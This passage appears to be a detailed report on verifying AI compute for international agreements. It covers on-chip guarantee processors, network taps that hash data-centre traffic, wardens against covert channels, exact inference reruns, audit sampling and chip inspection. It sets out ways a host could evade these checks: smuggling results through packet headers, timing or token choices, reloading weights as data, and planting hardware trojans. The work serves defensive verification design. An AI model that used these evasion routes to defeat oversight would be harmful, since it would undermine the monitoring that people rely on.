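C's log adds up to 105, which is correct. If each device had kept a single running total and added every total it received, C would have reached 210, because A's and B's early work arrived by more than one route. B's log still shows 40 for A at the end, which is also correct because A's last 10 units never affected anything on B.

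Petrie and Aarne estimate that the log would be about 30 megabytes for a million devices, which is small compared with the gigabytes that accelerators typically exchange. A network card that handles 100 gigabytes a second would send it in about 0.3 milliseconds. That delay could still be a problem for short, frequent messages, but intermediate devices could combine the counts for whole groups.

An accelerator may keep computing while its interlock sends a result, and the extra work could influence the last part of the data. The interlock therefore adds an allowance for this work in advance. For example, B's interlock might enter 27 instead of 25, then stop the transmission if B passes 27 before it finishes. It also holds back incoming data until the transmission finishes. The allowance doesn't grow with each message, because the other interlocks keep the highest figure rather than adding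 the figures together.

Outside data is harder to deal with because a host could train a model up to the limit, export it, restart the accelerators and reload the weights as "training data", with every counter back at zero. To prevent this, the interlock logs the hash and size of everything that enters. An auditor could later vouch for the data with that hash, perhaps after checking samples to confirm that people wrote it.

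The agreement could instead require a delay, with proof that the same hash existed some months earlier, for example on a public blockchain. Suppose each run may use up to 10^26 operations and the delay is three months. Reaching 10^27 would take ten runs with nine waits between them, or at least 27 months. Petrie and Aarne count ten restarts and get 30 months. A delay of a few seconds might be enough against runs that secretly work in parallel, because such runs need to exchange results constantly.

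### False declarations and errors that stay hidden

If the host in the example declares that only A and B trained the model, the certificate contradicts it, because the log lists C's session number with 30 units. If the host instead declares that A spent most of its time on unrelated inference, all 50 of A's units still count, because any of them could have influenced the data A sent. An honest host that wants to keep two jobs separate has to restart its accelerators between them. A reloaded model would show up as a large piece of unexplained data.

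The design assumes that each interlock can get an accurate local count from the chip's performance counters, the instructions sent to it, or its power use. If A's counter recorded only half its work, C's log would show 25 for A and a total of 80, and every signature would still be valid. The chip's power draw might reveal an error this large, but a modest one could easily go unnoticed.

A compromised interlock could also forward false figures for other devices. If B's interlock reported only 10 for A, C would still end up with the right figure, because it also receives A's figure directly and keeps the higher of the two. But if B's interlock reported 10,000 for A, the same rule would cause that number to spread through the group and stay there, and the host would appear to have broken the limit. Having each interlock sign its own count would prevent this but make the log longer.

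Some work goes uncounted even when every part functions properly. If B spent another 60 units trying to write synthetic training examples, discarded them all and sent nothing further, C's log would omit the 60. Whether they should count depends on the agreement. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the EU's method includes generating synthetic data, but it covers computing that contributes directly to updating the model. It's not obvious whether failed attempts qualify.

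### What the certificate contains

When C exports the model, its interlock can attach a certificate signed with its private key. The detailed version contains the full log, including the session numbers, the counts, and the hashes and sizes of any outside data. Petrie and colleagues would let the guarantee processors condense this in stages, for example from "A contributed 50, B 25 and C 30" to "the total was 105" and then to "the total was less than 200". The verifier needs only the last statement, which reveals much less about the host's work. The host should still keep the detailed log, because if it later combines this model with another result, the two totals alone would not show whether they include the same work.

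The ceiling in the claim has to allow for measurement error. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that the EU accepts estimates of training compute within a 30% margin. If the module's readings were no more accurate than that, the true total could be as high as about 137 when the measured total was 105. The module could then certify "less than 150" but not "less than 120".

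The verifier also has to know which model the number refers to and which rules the module applied, so a usable certificate would include a hash of the exported weights and the version of the checking rules. An existing format could carry most of this. *The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)* (Lundblade, Mandyam and colleagues, IETF draft, 2024) defines a standard for signed claims about a device. A short example in the draft contains a random number to show that the claim is fresh, a device identifier, a code for the manufacturer, and the software's name and version. Modules would accept new checking rules only if a preset quorum of the parties, k out of n, had signed them.

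A certificate for one model doesn't rule out a second model trained in secret. Petrie and colleagues therefore propose compute accounting, in which the host presents certificates for everything its accelerators did. If A, B and C could each have performed 60 units in the period, the host has to account for 180. In the example, that would be 105 units of training and 75 of idle time, which the guarantee processors can confirm. An accelerator that never had a module would be missing from both the capacity total and the certificates, so the verifier also needs a reliable list of the accelerators the host owns.

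## Recording traffic at the data centre boundary without a shared trusted chip

Guarantee processors need a module beside every accelerator. The other family of designs leaves the accelerators unmodified and records everything that enters or leaves the data centre. The host can still run a secret job inside, but the job is of little use until its results get out, which normally requires a cable. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a network tap called the Secure Gateway Device. It sits on every link between a cluster of accelerators and the outside world, and sends the verifier only hashes of the traffic. When the verifier challenges a hash, the host has to produce the data behind it and show that a declared job generated that data.

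The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published the first version in April 2026. Cankaya's system overview from the same year makes the tap part of a complete procedure, from recording to verdict. Both designs assume that rival states won't manage to build a complex chip they both trust, so neither design relies on one.

### One request, from tap to verdict

Suppose a customer sends a question to a chatbot in a monitored data centre. The question arrives encrypted, and a gateway at the edge of the network decrypts it. It then passes through the tap on its way to a server. The tap can't tell that it is a question, because it handles one long stream of bytes that also contains file transfers, administrators' logins and other customers' requests. In Cankaya's procedure, the question and its answer then go through these steps:

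1. The tap hashes the contents of each group of packets and sends the hashes out over an optical fibre. It does the same for the answer on its way out.
2. The host and the verifier both receive the hashes, note when they arrived and store them. The tap adds no timestamps of its own, because their last digits could hide a message.
3. The host keeps the traffic itself, along with a manifest that lists which hashes belong to which job.
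4. At some later date, the verifier picks hashes at random and sends them to an isolated audit facility inside the host's data centre.
5. The host gives the facility the matching traffic, the manifest entries and the settings needed to repeat the job.
6. Computers in the facility check the traffic against the hashes, reassemble the question and answer, and run the model again.
7. If the rerun gives the same answer, software checks whether the job was allowed, for example whether the model was on an approved list.
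8. The facility releases a short verdict to both sides. If it finds no problem, this may be only the list of hashes it checked.

The tap divides the stream without regard to where answers begin and end. Cankaya and colleagues give an example in which each hash covers 150 packets and each packet carries one token, which is a word or part of a word. If two answers contain 120 and 70 tokens, the first hash covers all of the first answer and 30 tokens of the second, so the host would have to submit both jobs to explain that hash. Larger groups produce fewer hashes to store, but each challenge requires more recomputation. Checking a single hash of a month's traffic would take a month's work.

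### Three ways to fail a challenge

The host fails the check outright if it can't produce the data or if the data doesn't match the hash. The agreement required it to keep everything, and even a small change to the data would change the hash. An honest host would therefore want good backups, since a failed disk would look the same as a deliberately destroyed record.

If a rerun gives a different output, the host may have lied about the job or its settings, or there may have been a technical fault. Cankaya would treat the mismatch as grounds for an investigation.

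The facility's own computers may also disagree with each other. If they do, the facility releases no verdict and an investigation begins, which may well find that one of the computers is at fault. What an investigation involves is partly a political question.

### Separate processors that check each other

The tap handles the host's secrets and produces the verifier's evidence, so both sides need it to work properly. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey of chip verification which found that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. They propose that each side supply and trust its own processors, and see enough of the other side's output to notice if something is wrong, instead of relying on a single chip that both have inspected.

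The verifier supplies the processor that computes the hashes and sends them over an optical link. A passive splitter on that link divides the light between two fibres, so the host gets an exact copy of what the processor sends. The host computes the same hashes from its own record of the traffic and compares them with the copy.

The verifier's processor could still hide a message in the timing or the fine physical properties of the light. To prevent this, the host supplies a relay that converts the light into an electrical signal and back, and forwards the hashes at times it controls. The relay could alter the hashes, so a second splitter returns a copy of the relay's output to the verifier's processor, which compares the copy with the hashes it sent.

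Both sides still have to trust the splitters, and the isolators that stop light from travelling backwards. These parts are much easier to inspect than a chip. The simplest splitter is two optical fibres with their glass cores fused together, which Cankaya says inspectors can check with a microscope. If they need to cut one open, they can replace it and take the original to a laboratory.

The audit facility works similarly, with at least three sets of computers, one trusted by the host, one by the verifier and one by a third party. All the sets receive the same inputs, and nothing leaves the facility until their outputs match. This check gives little protection if all the sets have the same flaw, so they need to come from different suppliers and share as little code as possible.

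These computers also have to rerun large AI models, which is far too much work for a chip simple enough to trust. Cankaya would use a small trusted processor to give the inputs to an ordinary, untrusted accelerator and compare the result with the host's claim. The accelerator never receives that claim, so a sabotaged one can't simply return the expected answer. The host might be able to hide the answer in the inputs it supplies, but it would also need to have sabotaged the other parties' accelerators.

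It's less clear how either side would raise the alarm if the processors in the tap disagreed. The other side would have a reason to block the message, and Cankaya lists a secure alarm channel as an open problem.

### Stopping the host from smuggling results out

A hash commits the host to the traffic it sent, but doesn't stop the host from hiding a message in that traffic. The sender can choose some of the values in each packet's header, which holds addresses and other bookkeeping information. For example, a server opening a connection typically picks one of about 28,000 port numbers, and this choice can carry almost 15 bits. Even one bit per connection, from a choice between two ports, adds up to about 10 megabytes a day at 1,000 connections a second.

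The Secure Gateway Device therefore includes an active warden, which rewrites traffic as it passes. The warden sets padding to zero and replaces port numbers, session identifiers and the starting sequence numbers that TCP uses to keep packets in order. It keeps a table of the replacements so that replies reach the right place. For TCP, it has to adjust the sequence numbers in every packet until the connection closes.

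The replacement values have to be unpredictable, because an outsider who could guess them might hijack a connection. But if either side chose the random values alone, it could use them to send messages. Cankaya and colleagues solve this with a coin flip:

1. Each side's device picks a random number and gives the other a hash commitment to it.
2. When both have committed, they reveal their numbers and check them against the commitments.
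3. They combine the numbers one bit at a time, writing 0 where the bits match and 1 where they differ.

If the host picks 1011 and the verifier picks 0110, the result is 1101. Neither can control the result, because each must commit to its own number before it learns the other's. A side that disliked the result could refuse to reveal its number, but the other would notice. The devices prepare these values in bulk and the warden uses them in order, so packets don't have to wait for a new value to be generated. Both sides watch the warden's output through splitters to check that it used the right values.

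The host could also send a message by varying the gaps between packets. The warden prevents this by holding packets briefly and releasing them on a fixed schedule. With a 10-millisecond window on a 100-gigabit link, the host could still send up to 19 bits per window by varying the number of packets. It could send far more by changing the order of packets from different connections. The warden would also fix the number of packets per connection and put the connections in a set order. The host could then still signal by opening and closing connections, but much more slowly.

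Faked breakdowns would leak data even more slowly. Cankaya and colleagues expect about 96 genuine hardware failures a day in a cluster of 200,000 GPUs. If the host used each one to cut off an 8,000-token answer at a chosen point, it could send about 13 bits per failure, or roughly 1 kilobit a day. That is far too slow to steal a model, but it is enough to send a short answer to an important question. The designers don't expect to block every bit, so the verifier would need other evidence, such as an account of how the accelerators spent their time, to catch a secret job with a very short result.

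### When a rerun gives a different answer

The largest remaining channel is the text the model writes. A chatbot normally picks each token partly at random, and the host can record the random seed so that the audit facility makes the same picks. A rerun may still give slightly different results. If the facility tolerates small differences, the host can encode a message by choosing among the acceptable tokens.

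From earlier research, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a host could hide about 0.1 bits per token in this way. For 200,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, this gives

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second.

At that rate, the host could smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This worst case assumes that every GPU is fully busy and that the host manipulates every answer. But this channel is so much faster than the others that cleaning up headers achieves little unless reruns become more exact.

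The differences arise because rounding depends on the order in which a GPU adds numbers, and that order varies with the chip, the software and the batch size (the number of requests the model processes together).

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, tested how much of this variation is truly random by running language models repeatedly on rented NVIDIA GPUs, using standard software without special settings. When the GPU type, software, number format, batch size and division of work stayed the same, the results generally matched to the last bit, even on different physical cards from two cloud providers. Changing the batch size usually changed the results, but changing the contents of the other requests in the batch never did.

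The only real randomness came from certain routines for compressed models, in which parallel processes add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. The model Qwen3 8B gave varying results with such a routine and identical results with a different one. A host can therefore avoid the problem by choosing different software.

For an exact rerun, the host would have to record five things:

- the type of GPU
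- the exact model weights
- how it divided the work among GPUs
- the software versions, including any custom code
- the batch size at each step.

Only the batch size changes while the model is running, and recording it takes one number per step. The host could instead use software that gives the same results for any batch size. An early version reduced throughput by about 20%, though DeepSeek reports minimal overhead for the software behind its V4 model. However, such software also removes the rounding differences between batch sizes, which can reveal in the output that a host added an undeclared request to a batch.

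The verifier may not need the same GPUs either. Cankaya wrote an emulator that reproduces a GPU's rounding on an ordinary processor, and tested it on a small model, Qwen3 4B. It matched four types of NVIDIA GPU exactly on one of the two main parts of a model layer. On the other, more complex part, it matched all 71 million values he compared at a length of 4,000 tokens.

These are strong results for inference on NVIDIA chips, but Cankaya did not test training, which more often adds numbers in an unpredictable order. Leading developers already tend to prefer predictable alternatives. The emulator also doesn't yet handle mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. Most leading models are of this type. Several mixture-of-experts models did give identical results when he reran them on real GPUs.

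*Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) replaces the usual arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic. Whole-number addition doesn't round, so the order of the additions doesn't change the total, and an ordinary processor and a GPU gave identical results. In a test on an image model, the whole-number version selected the same 65,536-pixel mask as the conventional one, although the underlying scores differed slightly. The reported speed gains are relative to the system's own slow baseline, so they don't show how much performance a host would lose by switching.

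Cankaya and colleagues also suggest letting the warden help choose the tokens. The cluster would send it about 50 candidates at each step, and the warden would add just enough noise to hide small rounding differences. They estimate this would add only microseconds to a step that takes about 30 milliseconds, but they haven't tested it.

### How many jobs the verifier has to check

With exact reruns, the sampling formula for catching a covert adversary, 1 − (1 − s)^m, applies directly. If the verifier checks 0.1% of all jobs, the results are:

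| Illicit jobs | Chance that all escape | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.999^100 ≈ 90.5% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.999^1,000 ≈ 37% | 63% |
| 5,000 | 0.999^5,000 ≈ 0.7% | 99% |

Cankaya prefers to start from the number of checks. If a fraction p of all jobs is illicit, n random checks will catch at least one illicit job with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. With 3,000 checks, the verifier has a 95% chance of detecting a host that misreports 0.1% of its jobs, however many jobs it runs.

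Even 0.1% of a large cluster's traffic can be a very large number of requests. Cankaya's example cluster of 200,000 GPUs handles about 17 billion requests a day, so 0.1% is 17 million. If only 1,000 of the day's requests were illicit, 3,000 checks would have about a 0.02% chance of finding one. The verifier would have to check 17 million requests to raise that chance to 63%. Rerunning them would take roughly 0.1% of the cluster's computing power, or about 200 GPUs if they worked as efficiently as the host's.

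Emulation would be practical only for much smaller samples. Cankaya estimates that tens to hundreds of ordinary processors could check between 3,200 and 32,000 sequences a day, but he has not yet optimised the emulator for speed. One expert told Baker and colleagues that emulating an AI chip takes on the order of 10,000 times as much computing.

Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually replace the audit facility. They would let the host prove that it ran a job as declared without revealing the data. An existing system, zkLLM, needs about 803 seconds on one GPU to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. Cankaya calculates that 100 GPUs could produce around 11,000 proofs a day. If all of them passed, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of requests were illicit. But these proofs work with whole numbers, and nobody has yet shown how to reproduce a GPU's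 exact rounding inside one.

### Storage, speed and tests so far

Cankaya and colleagues estimate how much data the host and the verifier would have to store for a cluster of 100,000 GPUs that together produce 200 million tokens a second. They assume each token leaves in its own packet with about 200 bytes of formatting, which gives 40 gigabytes a second. Over a year, the host would have to store about 1,260 petabytes of traffic. If the tap hashed every packet separately, the verifier would have to store 200 petabytes of hashes.

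At €500 for a 28-terabyte disk, one copy of the traffic would cost about €22.5 million, which they estimate is less than 1% of the cost of the data centre. Both storage figures are deliberately high. With one hash for every 150 packets, for example, the hashes would need only about 1.3 petabytes. The estimate covers only answers to customers, but a real data centre also sends out files, logs and backups. Cankaya lists the actual mix of traffic as an open question. He also wants almost all outgoing traffic to be reproducible from incoming traffic, and asks engineers how feasible that is.

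Hashing traffic at 40 gigabytes (320 gigabits) a second looks manageable. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 12 hashing circuits could handle about 410 gigabits a second. These would take up around 13% of a reconfigurable chip that costs $4,000 or less. Network taps are also an established product, and Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange operator, uses dozens of them to record trades.

The warden needs more work. The team's Python simulation ran at about 39 megabits a second, roughly 8,000 times too slow for the whole cluster. Python is a slow language for this purpose, and researchers at Rice University have built a warden from a programmable network switch that handles 100 gigabits a second. But a treaty would probably require building the warden's logic directly into circuits, which Cankaya reports nobody has done. The complete device also needs a hardware demonstration.

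### Whether the hash functions are strong enough

A host that found two streams of traffic with the same hash (a collision) could send the illicit one and later show the innocent one. Because it controls its own outgoing traffic, it could prepare both in advance. The storage estimate assumes SHA-256, a standard hash function, and the hardware estimate uses the newer SHA-3.

SHA-256 mixes its input in 64 steps, and researchers test it by attacking versions with fewer steps. *Pushing Collision Attacks on SHA-2 to 39 Steps* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack on 36 steps that needs about 2^58 operations, which is close to practical. Its attack on 38 steps needs about 2^104 operations, which is far from practical, and it reports no effective attack on 39 steps of SHA-256. *Quantum Resource Analysis of Low-Round Keccak/SHA-3 Preimage Attack* (Rezvani Gilkolaei and Ebrahimi, 2025)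 studies a way to recover an input from its hash when SHA-3 uses only 3 of its 24 rounds. It concludes that even this attack would be impractical with a quantum computer.

AI has also begun to find attacks on cryptography. Anthropic's *discovering cryptographic weaknesses* (July 2026) reports that its Claude model found a serious weakness in HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and a faster attack on a shortened version of the AES cipher. The paper's only reported result on a standard hash function is a less than tenfold improvement in attacks on the much older SHA-1. In *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, the cryptographer Aumasson (2026) judged that the AES result did not threaten the full cipher. *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, October 2026) reviewed the evidence and found some progress, but not yet against the most important systems.

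None of these results weakens the full versions of SHA-256 or SHA-3. If someone did find a practical collision attack later, the host couldn't use it to rewrite old records, because the new records would have to match hashes the verifier already holds, which is much harder than finding a collision. The parties to an agreement would need to replace the hash function for new traffic, so the hashing circuits should be easy to change.

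### What the design takes for granted

The tap is useful only if all data leaving the cluster passes through it. The host controls the building and could bypass the tap with a hidden cable or with signals sent by radio, sound, heat or the power line. Cankaya therefore assumes constant monitoring of the outer perimeter, the tap's cabling, everyone who enters, and the devices they touch. Sensors would also check for suspicious radio and sound signals, and inspectors would examine random samples of the sensors and optical parts. He thinks keeping hidden links below a few kilobits a second is much more realistic than eliminating them.

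The design also does little to control incoming information. Customers' questions can contain almost anything, so the host could hide instructions in them and start a secret job from outside. Cankaya and colleagues suggest that a warden might one day reword incoming requests without changing their meaning, but this could make the model's answers worse.

Training is harder to monitor than inference. For inference, a boundary around a few hundred AI chips can be enough, since most of the heavy traffic stays inside it. A training run may need a boundary around the entire cluster, or taps on the much faster links inside. According to Baker and colleagues, tapping every link between AI chips would require redesigning proprietary hardware that is sometimes in the same package as the chip.

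A tap also can't record anything in a data centre the verifier doesn't know about. Cankaya and colleagues leave this problem entirely to other measures. Baker and colleagues suggest choosing chips at random and checking their location and owner from manufacture until destruction, though this is harder for chips already in use. They expect external devices to work best where an agreement can tolerate a small share of undeclared computing. That share becomes more dangerous as developers learn to build capable models with less computing power.

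## Making the module simple enough for rivals to check

An optical splitter is simple enough to check with a microscope, but a guarantee processor is a computer, which is harder to check. Both sides have to believe that it does its job and nothing else. Designing it jointly helps, since each side can read the plans and question them. But one side may have put in a weakness that the other's engineers didn't recognise, and the factory may make something that differs from the plans.

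### How a flaw gets past both sides

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, cite two US encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG, which some people suspect the National Security Agency of deliberately weakening. Anyone could read the published standards, but such a weakness can be hidden in a table of numbers that looks arbitrary. Aarne and Petrie therefore want the partners to justify each design choice against the alternatives, so that a choice without a good reason would stand out. They expect after-the-fact checks to work better for software and logic than for the physical enclosure, because physical protection is a less established science.

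Even a flawless design passes through many companies before it becomes a chip. SEMI, the semiconductor industry's trade association, lists design teams in several countries, suppliers of design software and licensed circuit blocks, mask makers, foundries, packaging and testing firms, and distributors. No single company sees the whole supply chain. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) treats supply-chain tampering as the more serious threat from a state, because one change at the design, packaging or foundry stage can affect an entire production run.

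Extra functions make the module harder to check. Petrie and Aarne list 25 requirements for a full guarantee processor, including general-purpose logic, an accurate clock, encrypted storage and a way to install updates. Each has a good reason behind it. General-purpose logic, for example, lets the parties change the rules without replacing the hardware. But a device with 10 independent on/off settings has 1,024 possible states, and one with 30 has about a billion. A hidden switch could activate in only one of those states, so testers would have to try them all, which soon becomes impossible as settings are added. A processor that accepts updates also has to be safe with programs that nobody has written yet.

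### Nearly thirty years of warhead inspection

This problem arose in nuclear arms control long before it arose in AI. Before a state dismantles a warhead under a treaty, an inspector wants to confirm that the warhead is real. Measuring its radiation would confirm this but would also reveal secrets about its design. Researchers therefore began building information barriers, devices that measure the radiation, analyse it internally and display only a pass or a fail. The host must be sure that the device reveals nothing else, and the inspector must be sure that no hidden switch can make it display a false pass.

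Princeton Engineering's *Pac-Man-era microchip could help gobble up nuclear warheads* describes a visit by Russian inspectors to the United States in the early 2000s. The Americans showed them a green light as proof that some weapon components were genuine. One inspector replied that the light proved only that the Americans had a green LED and a battery.

Some barriers check for agreed attributes, such as a minimum amount of plutonium. Others compare the object with a template, a recording from a trusted reference warhead. The inspectors might choose that warhead at random from those already on missiles. Template systems can use simpler detectors and take minutes instead of hours, but the device has to store the recording, which is secret.

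Most designers of information barriers wanted a simple device, but few built one. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) reviews the attempts, starting with one that Brookhaven National Laboratory began in the late 1980s. A later American system used five computers, and its successor ran a version of Windows XP. A British-Norwegian project chose a simpler 8-bit processor, but Glaser thinks its device also became too complex. In his experience, people keep adding features until nobody fully understands the device. After almost thirty years of work, no barrier had satisfied both a host and an inspector.

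The Princeton team had itself built one of the complicated devices. *Disarmament Hacking 2.0*, by Kütt, Göttsche and Gläser, describes a $700 prototype built around a modern single-board computer running Linux. The prototype reliably distinguished its test objects, but the board's maker had not published the full hardware design.

For their next prototype, Kütt and Glaser used an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its MOS 6502 processor has only 4,237 transistors, while a modern processor has billions. Enthusiasts have reconstructed its whole circuit from photographs and built a working copy out of separate transistors. The processor's age also makes sabotage less likely. It was designed in the 1970s, so a saboteur would have had to plant a flaw useful against an inspection device that nobody had yet imagined, and the flaw would have had to stay hidden ever since.

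The team added two circuit cards, one to power a radiation detector and one to read it. A measurement goes as follows:

1. A gamma ray hits a crystal of sodium iodide, and the detector produces a voltage pulse whose height depends on the ray's energy.
2. The second card holds the peak of the pulse and converts it into one of 256 energy levels.
3. The computer adds one to its count for that level. The whole process takes about 50 microseconds, during which the device can't register another ray.
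4. It stops after 262,144 rays. At the 2,000 a second that Kütt and Glaser expect in a treaty inspection, this takes two to three minutes.
5. The program finds a known peak, produced by slightly radioactive welding rods around the detector, and uses it to correct the energy scale.
6. It merges the 256 levels into 12 broad bins and compares them with the template.

The comparison is a standard statistical test. If M is the count in a bin and T is the template's count for the same bin, the score is the sum over all 12 bins of

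(M − T)² / T.

A low score means a good match. If the template has 10,000 counts in a bin, a measurement of 10,100 adds 1 to the score, while a measurement of 11,000 adds 100.

Kütt and Glaser used small laboratory sources in place of warheads. Cobalt-60 served as the genuine item, and the fake was the same cobalt with a weak caesium-137 source placed farther from the detector. They measured each 150 times. The scores formed two clearly separate groups, with a pass mark of 100 between them. The detector readings were essentially as good as those from a modern commercial system. The program took up about 4,000 bytes and needed less than 1,500 bytes of working memory. Princeton Engineering puts the cost of the design at about $250.

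This shows that a very primitive computer can do the job, but not that two governments would accept the result. Real warheads of the same type differ with age and manufacture, so the parties would have to negotiate the pass mark. The device still stores a secret template, and its detector cards contain commercial parts that also need checking. Kütt and Glaser had yet to show how an inspector could confirm that a particular 6502 was genuine. They planned to try high-resolution X-ray microscopy and ways of establishing a chip's age or origin. They were also considering punched cards for storing the program and template, since anyone can see the holes.

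The prototype does not seem to have resolved the deadlock. Cankaya judged in 2026 that nuclear researchers had failed to build mutually trusted electronics more complex than extremely minimal custom chips. He also quotes a review that found no accepted way to prove that an electronic system has no vulnerabilities.

### What carries over to a fast network

The Apple's 6502 processor is too slow for the module. At its theoretical limit of 20,000 rays a second, with 8 bits for each, the Apple handles 160 kilobits a second. The traffic of the 100,000-GPU cluster in the tap design is 320 gigabits a second, two million times as much. Even if a 6502 could process one byte on every tick of its 1-megahertz clock, handling that traffic would take 40,000 of them.

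Most of the argument from age is lost too, because no chip from the 1970s is fast enough. The parties could recover some of it by buying ordinary parts that left the factory before anyone chose them for a treaty. A saboteur would then have to guess which parts the parties would use and what for.

A faster chip is also much harder to inspect. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) notes that inspectors can reliably image single-layer chips with large features. A leading chip has tens of billions of transistors across dozens of layers, and no known method can image them all without destroying the chip. Harack and colleagues expect chips that inspectors can check directly to be slower than the best available. The practical lesson from the Apple is therefore to have the part that both sides must trust do as little as possible, and to leave work that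 needs speed to parts that need less trust.

### Destroying a sample

*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys ways to check a chip against a threat model covering design through manufacture, and finds that no single technique gives enough protection. The most direct technique is to publish the design, choose finished chips at random, strip them down layer by layer and compare microscope images with the design. This destroys the chips being tested, so the evidence about the chips in service is statistical.

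Suppose a factory makes 1,000 modules and someone has altered 20 of them. Inspectors choose 100 at random and destroy them. They miss the plot only if all 20 altered modules are among the 900 survivors, which has a probability of

(900/1000) × (899/999) × … × (881/981) ≈ 12%.

They therefore have about an 88% chance of finding at least one altered module if they recognise every one they open. If they recognise only half, the chance falls to about 64%.

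| Altered modules out of 1,000 | Chance of detection if inspectors recognise every flaw | Chance if they recognise half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% |
| 5 | 41% | 23% |
| 20 | 88% | 64% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | over 99% |

The last column assumes that inspectors have an independent 50% chance of detecting the alteration in each altered module they examine. But a saboteur would probably make the same alteration every time. If the microscope can't show that alteration, inspectors won't find it however many modules they destroy.

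Some malicious changes to a chip don't show up in electron-microscope images. Chip designers assemble circuits from standard cells, each of which does a small logical job. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) studied images of four chips, made with processes from 90 to 28 nanometres, and found cells in all four that did different jobs but looked the same. The problem was markedly worse at 28 nanometres. They then designed a working backdoor for an open-source processor that this kind of inspection would not reveal. One person with access to the design files could swap the lookalike cells without the rest of the factory knowing.

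Designers can identify in advance the cells that look alike under imaging and avoid them, which adds little chip area and slows the chip only slightly. Joint designers are well placed to do this because they can agree on the list of cells before anyone draws the circuit. They can also choose an older, coarser manufacturing process. More expensive imaging might tell some of the lookalikes apart, but it would be difficult to apply evenly across a whole chip.

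Aarne and Petrie suggest destroying far fewer modules, perhaps one in 1,000. If 1,000 modules had been altered, the destroyed sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one, but if only 20 had been altered, the chance would be 2%. They would therefore add controls at the factory. Machines could require an international representative's approval before making a different design, and staff from each major bloc could watch production. A separate organisation would test every processor. Customers would receive their modules at random, so a saboteur couldn't steer an altered batch to a particular data centre.

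Some tests can be run on every module without damaging it. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) proposes measuring each chip's power use, examining chips with unusual readings more closely, and reserving full laboratory analysis for a few. Dorschel and colleagues suspect that their lookalike cells would be hard to detect with electrical tests, though they didn't try any.

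Sampling works best against a visible alteration to a whole production run, and badly against a single swapped module. Harack and colleagues warn that one modified device inside a group of AI chips might be enough to expose large amounts of data. Network taps are particularly hard to protect by sampling because a site needs so few of them. If a site needs ten, the parties could make 20 and destroy half, but a single altered tap would still have a 50% chance of being among the ten left.

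### Making the chip do less

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip of generic logic blocks that the buyer connects by loading a configuration file. Both sides can read the file, and the chip's maker doesn't know which blocks will do the sensitive work. Kütt and colleagues suggested moving everything in their first barrier onto its FPGA, which would have removed the need for a complex processor. Cankaya likewise proposes building taps from FPGAs that run no software.

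But the FPGA underneath is still a complicated commercial product. Kütt and Glaser later named FPGAs among the parts that made earlier barriers hard to trust, partly because such systems tend to include extra controllers with proprietary firmware. Anyone who can load a new configuration can change what the device does. Manufacturers sell FPGAs with specially protected supply chains, including for air-defence networks, but Cankaya says each side should still distrust any processor it didn't make and assemble at home, even after inspecting it.

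Fixed-function logic goes further, because its circuits can do only one job. Cankaya wants the tap's logic fixed, since it only has to hash traffic. An attacker would then have no program to replace, but changing the hash function could mean replacing the part. Changes to the treaty's rules are easier to accommodate, because programmable computers in the audit facility check the records for compliance later. A guarantee processor that enforces rules as the accelerator runs can't separate recording traffic from checking compliance so easily.

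Simple logic also makes formal proof practical. A formal proof shows mathematically, usually with a computer checking it, that a design meets its specification for every possible input, including the many that testers could never try. Aarne and Petrie think that software and the logical design of a guarantee processor are good candidates, and they mention seL4, an operating-system core with a proof of this kind, as a possible model. Cankaya considers proof realistic only for very small devices, such as ones that compare bits or manage slots in memory.

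A proof that the design is correct doesn't show that the manufactured chip matches it. Cankaya describes an experiment in which researchers sabotaged a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon. They added no circuits and left the layout alone, so the chip still looked almost exactly like the proven design, even under an electron microscope. A proof also covers only what is in the specification. If the specification defines the correct output but not when it should appear, the device could meet the specification and still send messages through the timing of its output.

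### Processors from rival makers

If nobody can prove that a processor is honest, the parties can use several from makers who are unlikely to conspire. Aarne and Petrie suggest passing everything through two guarantee processors with the same specification, one from each bloc. If their outputs differ, the device locks. Each processor could also sign with its own key, so that a claim counts only with both signatures. Countries outside the two blocs could rely on the result too, as long as they believed the blocs weren't colluding. Aarne and Petrie think duplicating the security hardware might raise its cost from 5% to 10% of the accelerator's, which they consider tolerable.

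Aarne and Petrie reject the cheaper option of having each bloc design the single processor that governs the other's chips, because a deliberate flaw could let one bloc restrict its rival's chips in unexpected ways.

With two processors, one breakdown stops the device. If each has a 1% chance of failing in a year, the device has about a 2% chance of stopping. A third processor allows a majority vote, so the device keeps working unless two fail, which has about a 0.03% chance of happening if the failures are independent. Harack and colleagues suggest that the host, the verifier and a credible third party each supply one processor. However, any two can outvote the third. A verifier that suspects the third party of favouring the host should insist that all three agree, and accept more stoppages.

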